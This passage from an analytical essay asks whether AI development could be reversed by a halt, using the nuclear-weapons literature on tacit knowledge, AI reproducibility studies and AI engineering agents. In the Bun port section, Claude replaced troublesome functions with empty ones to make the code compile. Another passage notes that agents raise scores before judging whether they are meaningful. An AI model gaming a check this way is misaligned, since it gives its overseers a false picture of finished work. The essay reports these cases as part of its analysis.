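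Detecting rearmament takes skill too. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed that the controlling agency do its own research on atomic explosives, because it might not otherwise recognise dangerous work. Ford makes the same argument for a disarmed world, under the heading "Set a Thief to Catch a Thief". If designers died out everywhere, countries would take longer to rebuild but might also take longer to notice a rival rebuilding, so the warning time could go up or down. An international inspectorate could keep some experts, but that would preserve the skill whose loss is supposed to slow rearmament.

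Governments can also fail to act on the warning they get. Ford cites the arms inspector David Kay, who noted that Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. Kay feared that governments in a disarmed world would be even more reluctant to find a violation, because finding one would force them to decide whether to rearm.

### Deterrence without weapons

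Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, wanted countries to keep the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), which Ford discusses at length, he looked for a way to get rid of the weapons without first creating a world government. He proposed using the threat of rearmament to deter breakout, one party's attempt, open or secret, to regain or pass a forbidden capability before the others can respond. If one country started building bombs, the others would build them too, and the cheat would gain nothing. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Treaties would allow each country to stay at an agreed level of readiness, protected against attack.

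Schell assumed that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could not disappear. Ford replies that this knowledge has many levels, and that a compact missile warhead requires much more of it than a large bomb like those of the 1940s. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told him that, years from now, staff who had never built or tested the current designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. One described how hard it had been to start making plutonium cores again after a ten-year gap, and asked whether they could do it after 20 years, or 50.

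Countries could reduce this problem by choosing a weapon that beginners would find easy to rebuild. Another expert asked Ford whether the task was to rebuild an F-22 fighter from scratch "or just a biplane". The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had made a similar point about a tank whose turret was best cast in a single piece. Only a few foundries could do that, so a country expecting to mobilise in a hurry would do better with a slightly worse turret made in several pieces. Awkwardly, doing the same with nuclear weapons would require countries to design new ones, and perhaps test them, on the way to abolishing them all.

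They would also have to keep good scientists interested for decades in weapons that nobody was making. Ford doubts that democracies would go on paying for this once the weapons were gone. He notes that the American laboratories were already struggling to keep staff while the country still had thousands of warheads.

The magazine Foreign Policy In Focus drew a more hopeful conclusion from Ford's paper, that nuclear knowledge might become too degraded to be of real use. That would undermine Schell's plan, which requires rebuilding to be quick so that a cheat will believe the others can catch up. The friction argument relies on the opposite, that rebuilding will be slow enough for the others to detect the attempt before it succeeds.

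The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought Schell's plan would fail even if countries kept their skills. He argued that only finished weapons deter, not the factories that could make them. He imagined an aggressor seizing territory before its victim could respond, then relying on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war to retake it. Fading skill would make this worse, because the aggressor would have more time to finish if its victim needed years to rebuild its weapons.

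### The race to rearm

Schelling worries most about what would happen in a major war. Each government would expect the others to start rebuilding as soon as war looked likely, so it would have to start as well. The first to get a weapon might use it on its enemies' nuclear laboratories and plants, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in to dismantle everything. In such a world, the former nuclear states and perhaps a dozen others would have plans for rapid rearmament and lists of one another's facilities to attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he writes, and it would be "a nervous world". (He allows for one milder outcome, in which the rivals agree to rearm together up to small arsenals, under the inspections already in place for disarmament.)

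This danger depends on how long rebuilding takes. Schelling supposes that India, having already made weapons, might need only a few weeks to make more. If countries had lost so much skill that they needed several years, most crises would end before anyone had a bomb, and countries would have less reason to panic when a crisis began.

Lost skill is better protection against a sudden breakout than against rearmament during a war lasting several years. Schelling points out that nobody had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before it ended. A country fighting for its survival could probably reinvent them in the same time, and it would already know that they work.

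Countries that feared such a race might also refuse to let their skills fade. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, predicts a "racing race", a competition to be able to rebuild fastest. Governments might switch to designs that are quick to assemble, or make components in advance and store them. They would probably also want to hold drills, which a rival could easily mistake for actual rearmament in a tense period.

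### When one side forgets faster

The formula for warning time leaves out the other side's ability to rebuild. Suppose country A breaks out, and country B detects this after a time *D* and starts to rebuild its own weapons. The period in which only A is armed is

*G* = *D* + *R*(B) − *R*(A)

Suppose countries A and B each need five years to rebuild, and B starts when it detects A's work, one year after A begins. A is then the only one with the bomb for one year. If both forget so much that they need ten years, A's lead is still one year, but B has had much longer to try diplomacy, sanctions or an attack on A's plants. If only B forgets, and now needs eight years while A still needs five, A's lead grows to four years. Lost skill therefore shifts the balance towards the country that remembers more, unless both forget equally.

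Ford expects some countries to forget more than others. Russia has kept remaking its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then maintained them, so Russia can probably produce plutonium cores in far greater numbers. A dictatorship could order its specialists to stay in their jobs, but a democracy would have to make the work attractive. A country with simpler designs also has less to remember. One side might lose months or years to a problem like Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had forgotten how to make. It might not discover the problem until it tried to rebuild, so neither side could be sure how long its own rebuilding would take, let alone its rival's.

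Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual" arsenals, thought this "a rather easy problem to solve". He argued that a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let one side destroy the other's arsenal in a first strike. Ford is rightly unconvinced. Mazarr's argument works once both countries have substantial arsenals again, but at the start of a race one country may have a few weapons while the other has none.

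Uneven loss of skill could even set off the race to rebuild. Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons* points out that a country that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start earlier in a crisis. A treaty could in theory require every country to have the same rebuilding time, but Ford thinks this is essentially impossible. Designs are secret, industries differ, and every country would be tempted to keep a small lead.

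### Taking the whole system apart

These calculations cover only a country's ability to rearm. Ritchie separates this capacity from intent, or whether a government wants its weapons back, and argues that lasting disarmament has to address both. He accepts that a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost would probably succeed, so he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and asks how much would be enough.

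Ritchie builds on a scale that researchers at VERTIC, a British organisation specialising in verification, proposed in 2011. At the lower end, a country has dismantled its warheads but kept the components and everything else. At the upper end, it has given up all its means of producing warheads. Ritchie extends the scale to civilian reactors and fuel plants, since these also make rearmament easier. He notes, however, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees countries the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

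Ritchie also borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using something, but the materials and the skilled people remain and can be brought back together fairly easily. In strong decline, the materials and the skilled people are gone. The country with fifty designers would be in weak decline after ten years. After thirty-five it would be close to strong decline, but only if it had also got rid of its plants and material.

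Intent depends more on what people think the weapons are for and on the institutions that support them. Ritchie compares a lasting rejection of nuclear weapons with the rejection of slavery or chemical warfare. Britain could in principle bring either back, but only after social changes that are hard to imagine. If the nuclear powers came to see the bomb this way, they would worry less about a rival that could rebuild faster. But inspectors can't easily check intent, and a new government might change its mind much faster than it could train a weapons designer.

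Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers had less reason to choose a nuclear career, and the laboratories lost experienced people. Critics accused the Clinton administration of "erosion by design". Ritchie thinks the system might eventually have collapsed if nobody had intervened. But the country still wanted its weapons, so the government noticed the decline and paid to reverse it.

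## Written and unwritten knowledge in machine learning

Nobody had recorded the impurity that made Fogbank work, because nobody had noticed it. Training a neural network leaves a much fuller record. Developers do everything to a model through a computer, so if they keep the code, the data and the settings, they also keep any important detail they never noticed. Somebody else could run the same files and get nearly the same model without understanding why it works.

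This makes P1, the premise that building the technology takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge, look weaker for AI than for the bomb. But a party that broke a halt might not have the old developers' files. Even if it did, it would probably want a better model than theirs and might have to train it on different chips. The files would then be only a starting point, and the party would need people who could judge what to change.

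### What developers write down

Machine learning researchers publish papers describing their methods, and many also release their code, with configuration files that record settings such as the learning rate. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference in the field, and had an AI agent check what the authors had released. Of the 687 papers the agent could fully verify, about 77 percent came with code and data, and 33 percent also came with trained weights.

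Some companies also publish details of their engineering. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it included some of the software it uses to spread computation across many chips, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). Meta's researchers published the log they kept while training the large language model OPT-175B, which describes the crashes and restarts.

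The public record has gaps, though. Researchers usually publish the experiments that worked and leave out the ones that failed. Companies that release their models' weights often won't say what mixture of data they trained on. Papers seldom explain how an engineer decides whether a sudden jump in the error will pass or ruin an expensive training run, or how a team of hundreds divides up the work.

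Much of this knowledge is secret but not tacit. A company's failed experiments are recorded in its logs, and its data mixture is in a file. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and it would survive a halt as long as somebody kept the files. An engineer's sense of when to stop a run, or of which failed experiments deserve another try, is a better candidate for tacit knowledge.

According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly leave the running of experiments to AI agents but decide for themselves which results to trust. Deciding which results to trust is close to what weapon designers called judgment.

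### What forty papers left out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to measure the missing knowledge. They built an AI system that reads a machine learning paper and writes a program to reproduce its results. Writing the program involves many small decisions, and the researchers count a decision as tacit if the system can't settle it from the paper alone but can with more help. They then borrow Collins's three kinds, and separate them by how much help the system needs:

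- Relational knowledge becomes available once the system can also read the related papers that the paper cites, and their code.
- Somatic knowledge requires the system to run its own program as well, and learn from the error messages and scores.
- Collective knowledge requires it to compare many programs from across the field and work out what they have in common.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommending products, analysing time series and learning from graphs (networks of linked items). For each paper they compared the score *p* of the authors' own program with the score *q* of the system's version:

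gap = |*p* − *q*| / max(*p*, *q*)

A gap of zero means the two programs do equally well. A program that won't run scores zero, which makes the gap 100 percent. The system's average gap was 10 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the best earlier system and about 80 percent for a simple coding agent using the same language model.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the system could no longer run and correct its program, the gap rose to about 50 percent. Without the lessons from across the field, it was 37 to 39 percent. Removing the detailed comparison with related papers' code left a gap of only 22 to 25 percent, even though more than 70 percent of the system's first draft normally came from that code.

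These results make it less likely that AI could be uninvented by forgetting. Most of what the papers left out could be recovered from other people's files and by trial and error on a computer, and both would still be available after a halt. The system also wrote down some of the collective knowledge by working through 191 other papers and compiling a list of common practices, which began with basic rules of programming and later included training tricks. Other language models also did better when given the list, although Collins had thought this kind of knowledge the hardest to make explicit.

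But Li and colleagues use his terms loosely. Reading an error message is not much like balancing on a bicycle, and an experienced researcher could probably have listed many of those training tricks if asked. Their definition also excludes any knowledge that the system could not recover, however much help it had.

The system also had the paper's score as a target, so a lower score showed that something was wrong and the system could try again. Developers training a new and larger model have no published score to aim at and can't afford many attempts.

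### AI agents and published papers

Tests of whether AI agents can reproduce research papers also give a rough idea of how much a published paper conveys. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the original code. The researchers who wrote those papers helped divide the work into 8,316 small tasks that could be graded separately. The best agent at the time scored 21 percent. People with doctorates in machine learning tried three of the papers and reached about 41 percent after 48 hours, so working from a paper alone was hard for trained people too.

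The scores have since risen sharply. In August 2026 Alibaba reported 93 percent for its Qwen3.8-Max model. According to MindStudio's summary, Alibaba's comparison table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5 percent. Alibaba also gave its model a paper on choosing training data, without any code. The Decoder reports that in about five days the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method on a mathematics test.

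In the stricter NeurIPS test, Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 of the papers and picked one important number from each. An agent received the paper and whatever the authors had released, and it succeeded only if its own experiment produced that number, within a tolerance.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
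| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

(The remaining papers either reported no experiments or depended on something the agents couldn't get.)

These rates are much lower than the latest PaperBench scores. One reason is that PaperBench gives partial credit. The best agent in the NeurIPS test got at least a partial result on 67 percent of the papers that came without weights, but fully reproduced only 27 percent. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest models would probably have done better.

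How the agents failed is more useful for P1 than the rates. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write out the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of only 29 percent of the available computer time. The agents mostly needed better habits, the kind a student learns from a careful supervisor, and more documents might not have helped them much.

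The best agent still failed on most of the papers that came with all their files. Sometimes the old software wouldn't install on the researchers' newer chips. For seven papers, a setting in the released files contradicted the one in the paper. Both problems would get worse during a long halt, because software stops working as the machines and programs around it change, unless somebody keeps updating it. Stored code therefore isn't quite as permanent as a book in a library.

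A reproduction may fail because the paper is wrong rather than because knowledge is missing. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from another conference, ICML. Abid (2026) reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 Papers from ICML* that they fully reproduced 266 papers (about 12 percent), confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent, and disputed or disproved at least one claim in 23 percent. For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results.

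All these experiments are tiny compared with training a leading model. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. At very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes some 40,000 times as many. Even within the test's narrow range, the agents did worst on the papers that needed the most compute, reproducing one result in 48 attempts. They used only 6 percent of their computer time on those papers, so a shortage of compute wasn't the reason. The researchers suspect that experiments needing more compute are also more complicated.

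### Copying the leaders

The history of the leading models is better evidence about large training runs. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights. The first successful attempt to copy it, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months later. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to copy it too but did not succeed.

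Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Most of the ideas were public and the data were fairly cheap. He estimated that the core team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of weights, including debugging at that size. This is far less than the five years it took to train one useful weapons designer, but developers now train much larger models, so the requirement may have grown.

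Experience and compute could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that a developer with about $2 million to spend on compute would have needed the skill and equipment of one of the top three to seven AI companies to train a model of that size, while a developer with about $10 million could have afforded failed runs and wasted chip time and would have needed only four people with two years' experience between them.

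Even Meta, which was copying OpenAI's work, had to experiment a lot. Cottier estimates that the compute for Meta's whole project cost about $6 million, of which the final run cost only $1.7 million. The figures for OpenAI were $49 million and $12 million. Experiments and failed attempts therefore made up only a slightly smaller share of Meta's compute spending than of OpenAI's. Meta still spent far less overall, largely because chips and public software had improved in the meantime.

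DeepMind, which already had the people and the chips, produced a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google had been slower because they hadn't realised how useful such models would be. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar point about knowing that a bomb could work.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024 and said little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, with open weights. Other companies followed within months, as recounted in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used around a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI, although its figure for OpenAI is largely a guess.

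The copiers had more than documents to work from, so this is weaker evidence against P1 than it looks. Epoch AI points out that researchers gossip and change employers, so methods can spread through people as well as papers, as they did with the TEA laser. The copiers were also working teams who had trained large models a few months earlier, so they resemble the Los Alamos staff of 1950 more than newcomers starting again after a long halt.

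Epoch AI also estimates that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They shouldn't need so much experimentation if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Presumably they run some of the experiments to search for new ideas, but they must run others to find out which known ideas work in their own systems.

### Secrets and know-how

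People close to the leading companies disagree about how much those companies know that others don't. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 essay for the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris guesses that working inside one would be worth about as much to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. He doesn't think the companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

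Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts more weight on skill. In August 2025 John Collison interviewed him on the podcast Cheeky Pint and asked how an AI company can protect its lead when its staff could leave. He said that simple ideas, such as a small change to a network's design, don't stay secret for long because others discover or hear about them. But some methods are very hard to build or depend on a knack, and he called these "more collective things that are more difficult to leak". He thinks more of the value lies in such methods as the field matures.

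They disagree less than they seem to. Both think that simple ideas spread outside the companies. Shlegeris was asking what an outsider would learn that helps make AI safer, and he set aside the other advantages of working at a company, so his figure of two and a half months is not an estimate of how long an outsider would take to learn to train a leading model. He also concedes that developers of open-weight models have probably trained them partly on the answers of leading models. If so, the gap in methods is larger than the small gap between the models suggests.

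Some important secrets lasted longer than two and a half months. Shlegeris says OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models quiet for at least ten months before it released o1. OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how best to balance a model's size against the amount of training data before DeepMind published the rule. He thinks outsiders still know very little about how companies train a model's character. But these are mostly facts and methods that somebody could write in an email, so they are evidence of secrecy rather than tacit knowledge.

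Amodei's account is closer to what weapon designers said about their own work, and it deserves some of the same suspicion. Collison had asked him how an AI company can defend its business, and investors would be reassured to hear that it has know-how rivals can't copy. Amodei also says in the same interview that Anthropic tells its staff only the secrets they need to know. That precaution makes sense only if some of what Anthropic knows could be put into a few sentences that would help a rival.

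High pay is the most obvious evidence for Amodei's view. By 2025 some companies were reportedly offering individual researchers $100 million. According to Epoch AI, even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies would hardly pay this much if they could get the same knowledge from published papers.

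But they may be paying for something other than tacit knowledge. A recruit can bring a rival's explicit secrets. A researcher who directs a very large budget is also worth a lot. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher's choices make that spending 1 percent more productive. That researcher is worth $100 million a year, even if a capable replacement could learn the job in six months. In a close race, the company may not be able to wait that long.

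If the valuable know-how is collective, as Amodei says, hiring one person should bring only a small part of it. The huge offers to individuals fit that idea poorly. So does DeepSeek's success, since its junior staff earned about half as much and still produced a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's. High pay is therefore decent evidence that experienced people save companies time, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long a country without such people would need to train them.

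P1 therefore seems to hold for AI in a weaker form than for the bomb. Someone with the published papers and code can learn to train small models largely by trial and error. Experienced people have saved developers of the largest models money and months of work, though nobody outside the companies can say how many. No published result suggests that learning to train such models would take close to the decade that a weapon designer needed to become fully trained.

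### What permitted work would keep alive

According to P3, tacit knowledge dies out when people stop using it. Under most proposals for a halt, people would keep using much of it. These proposals would limit the training of more capable systems, usually by capping compute, but not ordinary machine learning. Universities would still teach students to train networks, and companies would still adapt existing models for their customers.

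Nuclear power does the same for some bomb-making skills, but the overlap is much greater in machine learning. A reactor is very different from a bomb, whereas small and large language models often run on nearly the same code, and the people who train them read the same kinds of graphs and make many of the same mistakes. After twenty years of a halt, there could easily be more people with this basic skill than there are now.

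The skill most likely to lapse is running the largest training jobs. Thousands of chips have to exchange results after almost every step, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others, and engineers learn to find the fault quickly. Companies that kept offering existing models to the public would still need people to look after big data centres. But most customers' requests are independent and a data centre can handle them separately, so its staff would get little practice at making all the chips work together.

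Under a strict cap on compute, researchers would also lose practice in judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, because they could not test it on the large one. Epoch AI says that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to test whether new methods still work as models grow. In one case that gentic.news reports, copies of Claude working as researchers used models with up to 4 billion weights and found a promising way for a weak model to train a stronger one. The method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it in its full training system for Claude Sonnet 4.

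AI researchers could also become overconfident, as some weapon designers did during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a large training run's performance from the results of small ones. During a halt, researchers could refine these formulas for years without finding out where they fail.

The habits of large teams, which Sims called transactional knowledge, would probably be lost too. Leading AI companies may be especially vulnerable to this because each compartmentalizes its secrets. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and outsiders don't, but that still leaves a lot that any one employee wouldn't know. A government that hired ten former employees twenty years later would get people who knew overlapping parts of the job, and it would have to rebuild the organization that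 once connected those parts.

Nobody has measured how fast this knowledge would fade, because AI development has never halted. Deaths and retirements should matter less at first than they did for the bomb, since the field grew recently and many of its people are young. But their experience might go out of date before they retire, since an engineer who knew every weakness of the chips of 2026 would be less help with those of 2046.

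Developers might also recover this kind of lost skill fairly quickly. A nuclear test destroyed much of its own evidence, but a failed training run leaves a complete log, and developers can usually restart from the last saved copy of the weights. A team with enough chips could make and correct many mistakes in a year. Cottier's figures for GPT-3 support this, since a larger budget could make up for a good deal of inexperience. However, this is an inference from much smaller models, and a failed run at today's largest scale would waste far more money.

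How much skill lapsed would depend on where governments set the cap. Suppose the largest run before a halt used 10²⁷ operations. If the cap were 10²⁵, engineers would stay in practice on jobs a hundredth of that size, and a party that broke the cap would have to relearn only how to scale up by a factor of 100. If the cap were 10²², the gap would be a factor of 100,000, and perhaps nobody still working would ever have used more than a few dozen chips on a single job.

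## Model weights and AI agents as stores of skill

A saved AI model that can do part of an engineer's job might help engineers who had lost practice at large training runs. This possibility is a problem for P2, the premise that tacit knowledge lives in people, who pass it on only through shared practice. No weapons laboratory had such a model in 1995, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had little reason then to make an exception for computers. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they called tacit knowledge a "major barrier" to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines.

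Tacit skill was hardest to store in programs that ran on written rules. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules, so the programs lacked anything the specialists couldn't put into words. Nobody has to state the rules for a neural network. Training adjusts its weights until its output resembles a set of examples, which may reflect a skill that the people who produced them never described.

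MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that nobody can copy a skill that people can't put into words, so every newcomer has to learn it from scratch. Model weights are an exception, because nobody can read them as a set of instructions but any computer can copy them exactly. A laboratory that had spent ten years training one weapons designer needed another ten to train the next, whereas a company that may spend months training a model can make a second copy for almost nothing.

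### Whether this is tacit knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether language models know anything. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted a middle ground between a program that explicitly stores a rule, which a programmer could read off, and a system whose behaviour merely fits the rule, regardless of how it works inside. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might be using their ears or their pupils, and its answers could fit either rule.

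On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule covers and nobody can simply read the rule off the system. Suppose a model completes twelve differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If it has memorised each sentence separately, it only conforms to the rule. It has tacit knowledge if one mechanism produces all twelve answers, in which case a researcher who alters that mechanism should see them all change together.

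Davies thought neural networks would fail this test. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical feature that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that the feature needn't be identical. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. That similarity may be enough to trigger the same mechanism.

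Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited some weights in one of its middle layers to change its answer about a fact, for instance so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit mostly carried over to reworded questions and didn't affect unrelated facts, as Davies's test requires. But other researchers later found that editing different layers worked about as well, so Meng's group may not have located the mechanism that produces the answers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and sets aside the objection that knowledge requires beliefs and concepts, which a model may not have.

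Even if Budding is right, this kind of tacit knowledge is quite different from what Polanyi and Collins had in mind. People can easily state where the Eiffel Tower is, and that knowledge counts as tacit in GPT-J only because the model stores it in a form that people can't easily read. Storing such a fact isn't evidence that a model has a craftsman's feel for materials or a designer's judgment. A follower of Collins might also deny that a model can have collective tacit knowledge, because it doesn't take part in a community as people do.

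The question of reversibility doesn't depend on whether philosophers would call a model's abilities knowledge. A government restarting AI development would care whether a saved model could find the fault in a training run. If the model can do the job and the file can be copied, people can store the skill without practising it.

### A stored warhead and a stored model

A warhead's materials decay in storage, and its replacement may differ from it in ways that someone has to judge. A model's weights don't decay. The disks that store them can fail, but the owner can keep several copies and check them with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the chance that a damaged file would produce the right checksum is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible.

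But the file is useless by itself. Its owner also needs the code that runs the network, the table that splits text into tokens, working chips, and somebody who can get them all to work together. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a reasonable speed takes about three H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Old software may not work on newer chips, and different types of chips may round numbers differently, so the same weights can give slightly different answers.

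Anthropic's treatment of its old models shows the difference between keeping a model and running it. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still withdraws old models from use, because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. *Model deprecations* adds that retiring old models makes room for new releases. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

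(Anthropic also interviews its models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. Livermore did something similar when it videotaped Seymour Sack, but the laboratory had no way of keeping Sack's abilities as well.)

### Running a saved model and training a better one

Anyone who has a model's weights, its code and enough suitable chips can run it as well as its developers did, so P2 is false of this ability. The skill that went into the model stays available even if everyone who trained it has retired, and running the model takes far less compute than training it did. By the usual rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per weight for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took about 30 million times as many.

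A model's weights contain no usable record of the failed experiments, data choices and hardware fault-finding that went into training it. A government with only the weights could run the model indefinitely without learning how to train a better one. It could train the model further on new examples, which costs much less than starting again, but a large improvement would probably still require a large new training run.

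A saved model helps with that run only as far as it can do the work of AI engineers. In 1995 no program could do much of this work. By 2026 models could do a lot of it. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software engineering and from inside one AI company.

### One engineer and sixty-four copies

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines in eleven days while one engineer supervised, with about 64 copies of the model working at once at the busiest times. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year.

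The copies needed Sumner's direction. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files. When the full job started, the copies began undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile (that the computer could turn into a working program), and Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers were also copies, and at least two of them checked the work of each copy that wrote code. They saw only the changes and had to look for reasons the code was wrong.

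Sumner also had a set of tests that made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version passed all of them but still had 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check in the code that Zig always ran. Rust left such checks out of the finished program, so the step never happened. Weapons engineers had the same trouble deciding when a remade part was the same as the old one.

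Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models. But the result is easy to check. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The port is good evidence about one problem a long halt would create. A party that took old training software out of storage would probably have to adapt it to new chips. Like Sumner, it would have a complete working original and a way to test whether the new version matched it. A few engineers with a saved model might do in weeks what would once have taken a team a year. The port is weaker evidence about training a better model, because there would be no original to match.

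### AI work inside an AI company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Claude let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high.

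Some of the examples involve the kind of skill that would matter after a halt. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that finding it would normally have taken two or three days.

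Engineers seem most likely to lose the skill of finding faults across a large set of chips under a cap on compute, so the crash is a particularly relevant case. But it is a single incident, chosen by a company that sells the model. Anthropic counts it among the most open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded on these 76 percent of the time in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. That figure covers problems of all kinds, so the rate for faults in training jobs could be quite different.

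The evidence on research is more mixed. In Anthropic's experiment on using a weak model to train a stronger one, two human researchers spent about a week closing 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also disappointed at full scale, which an experienced researcher might have anticipated. This suggests that agents can be very good at raising a score before they are good at judging whether it is meaningful.

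Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgment improved over those five months, if one copy of Claude is a fair judge of another. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the test included only moments when they had gone wrong.

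Anthropic says that, for now, people are better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. If agents did four-fifths of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, a five-year project would still take a year. And if only experienced people could do the rest, a party without such people would have to train them first.

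This limit may not last. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance of a model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic would benefit from people believing this, but if he is right, a saved copy of that model would preserve the ability to train better ones. The date of a halt would then matter, because a halt agreed in 2029 might leave behind models that don't need the skilled direction that 2026 models do.

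### Drawing out what experts can't say

Models might also preserve skill by helping to write it down. One weapons designer tried and failed to put his judgment into a textbook. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do better by studying what experts do instead of asking them.

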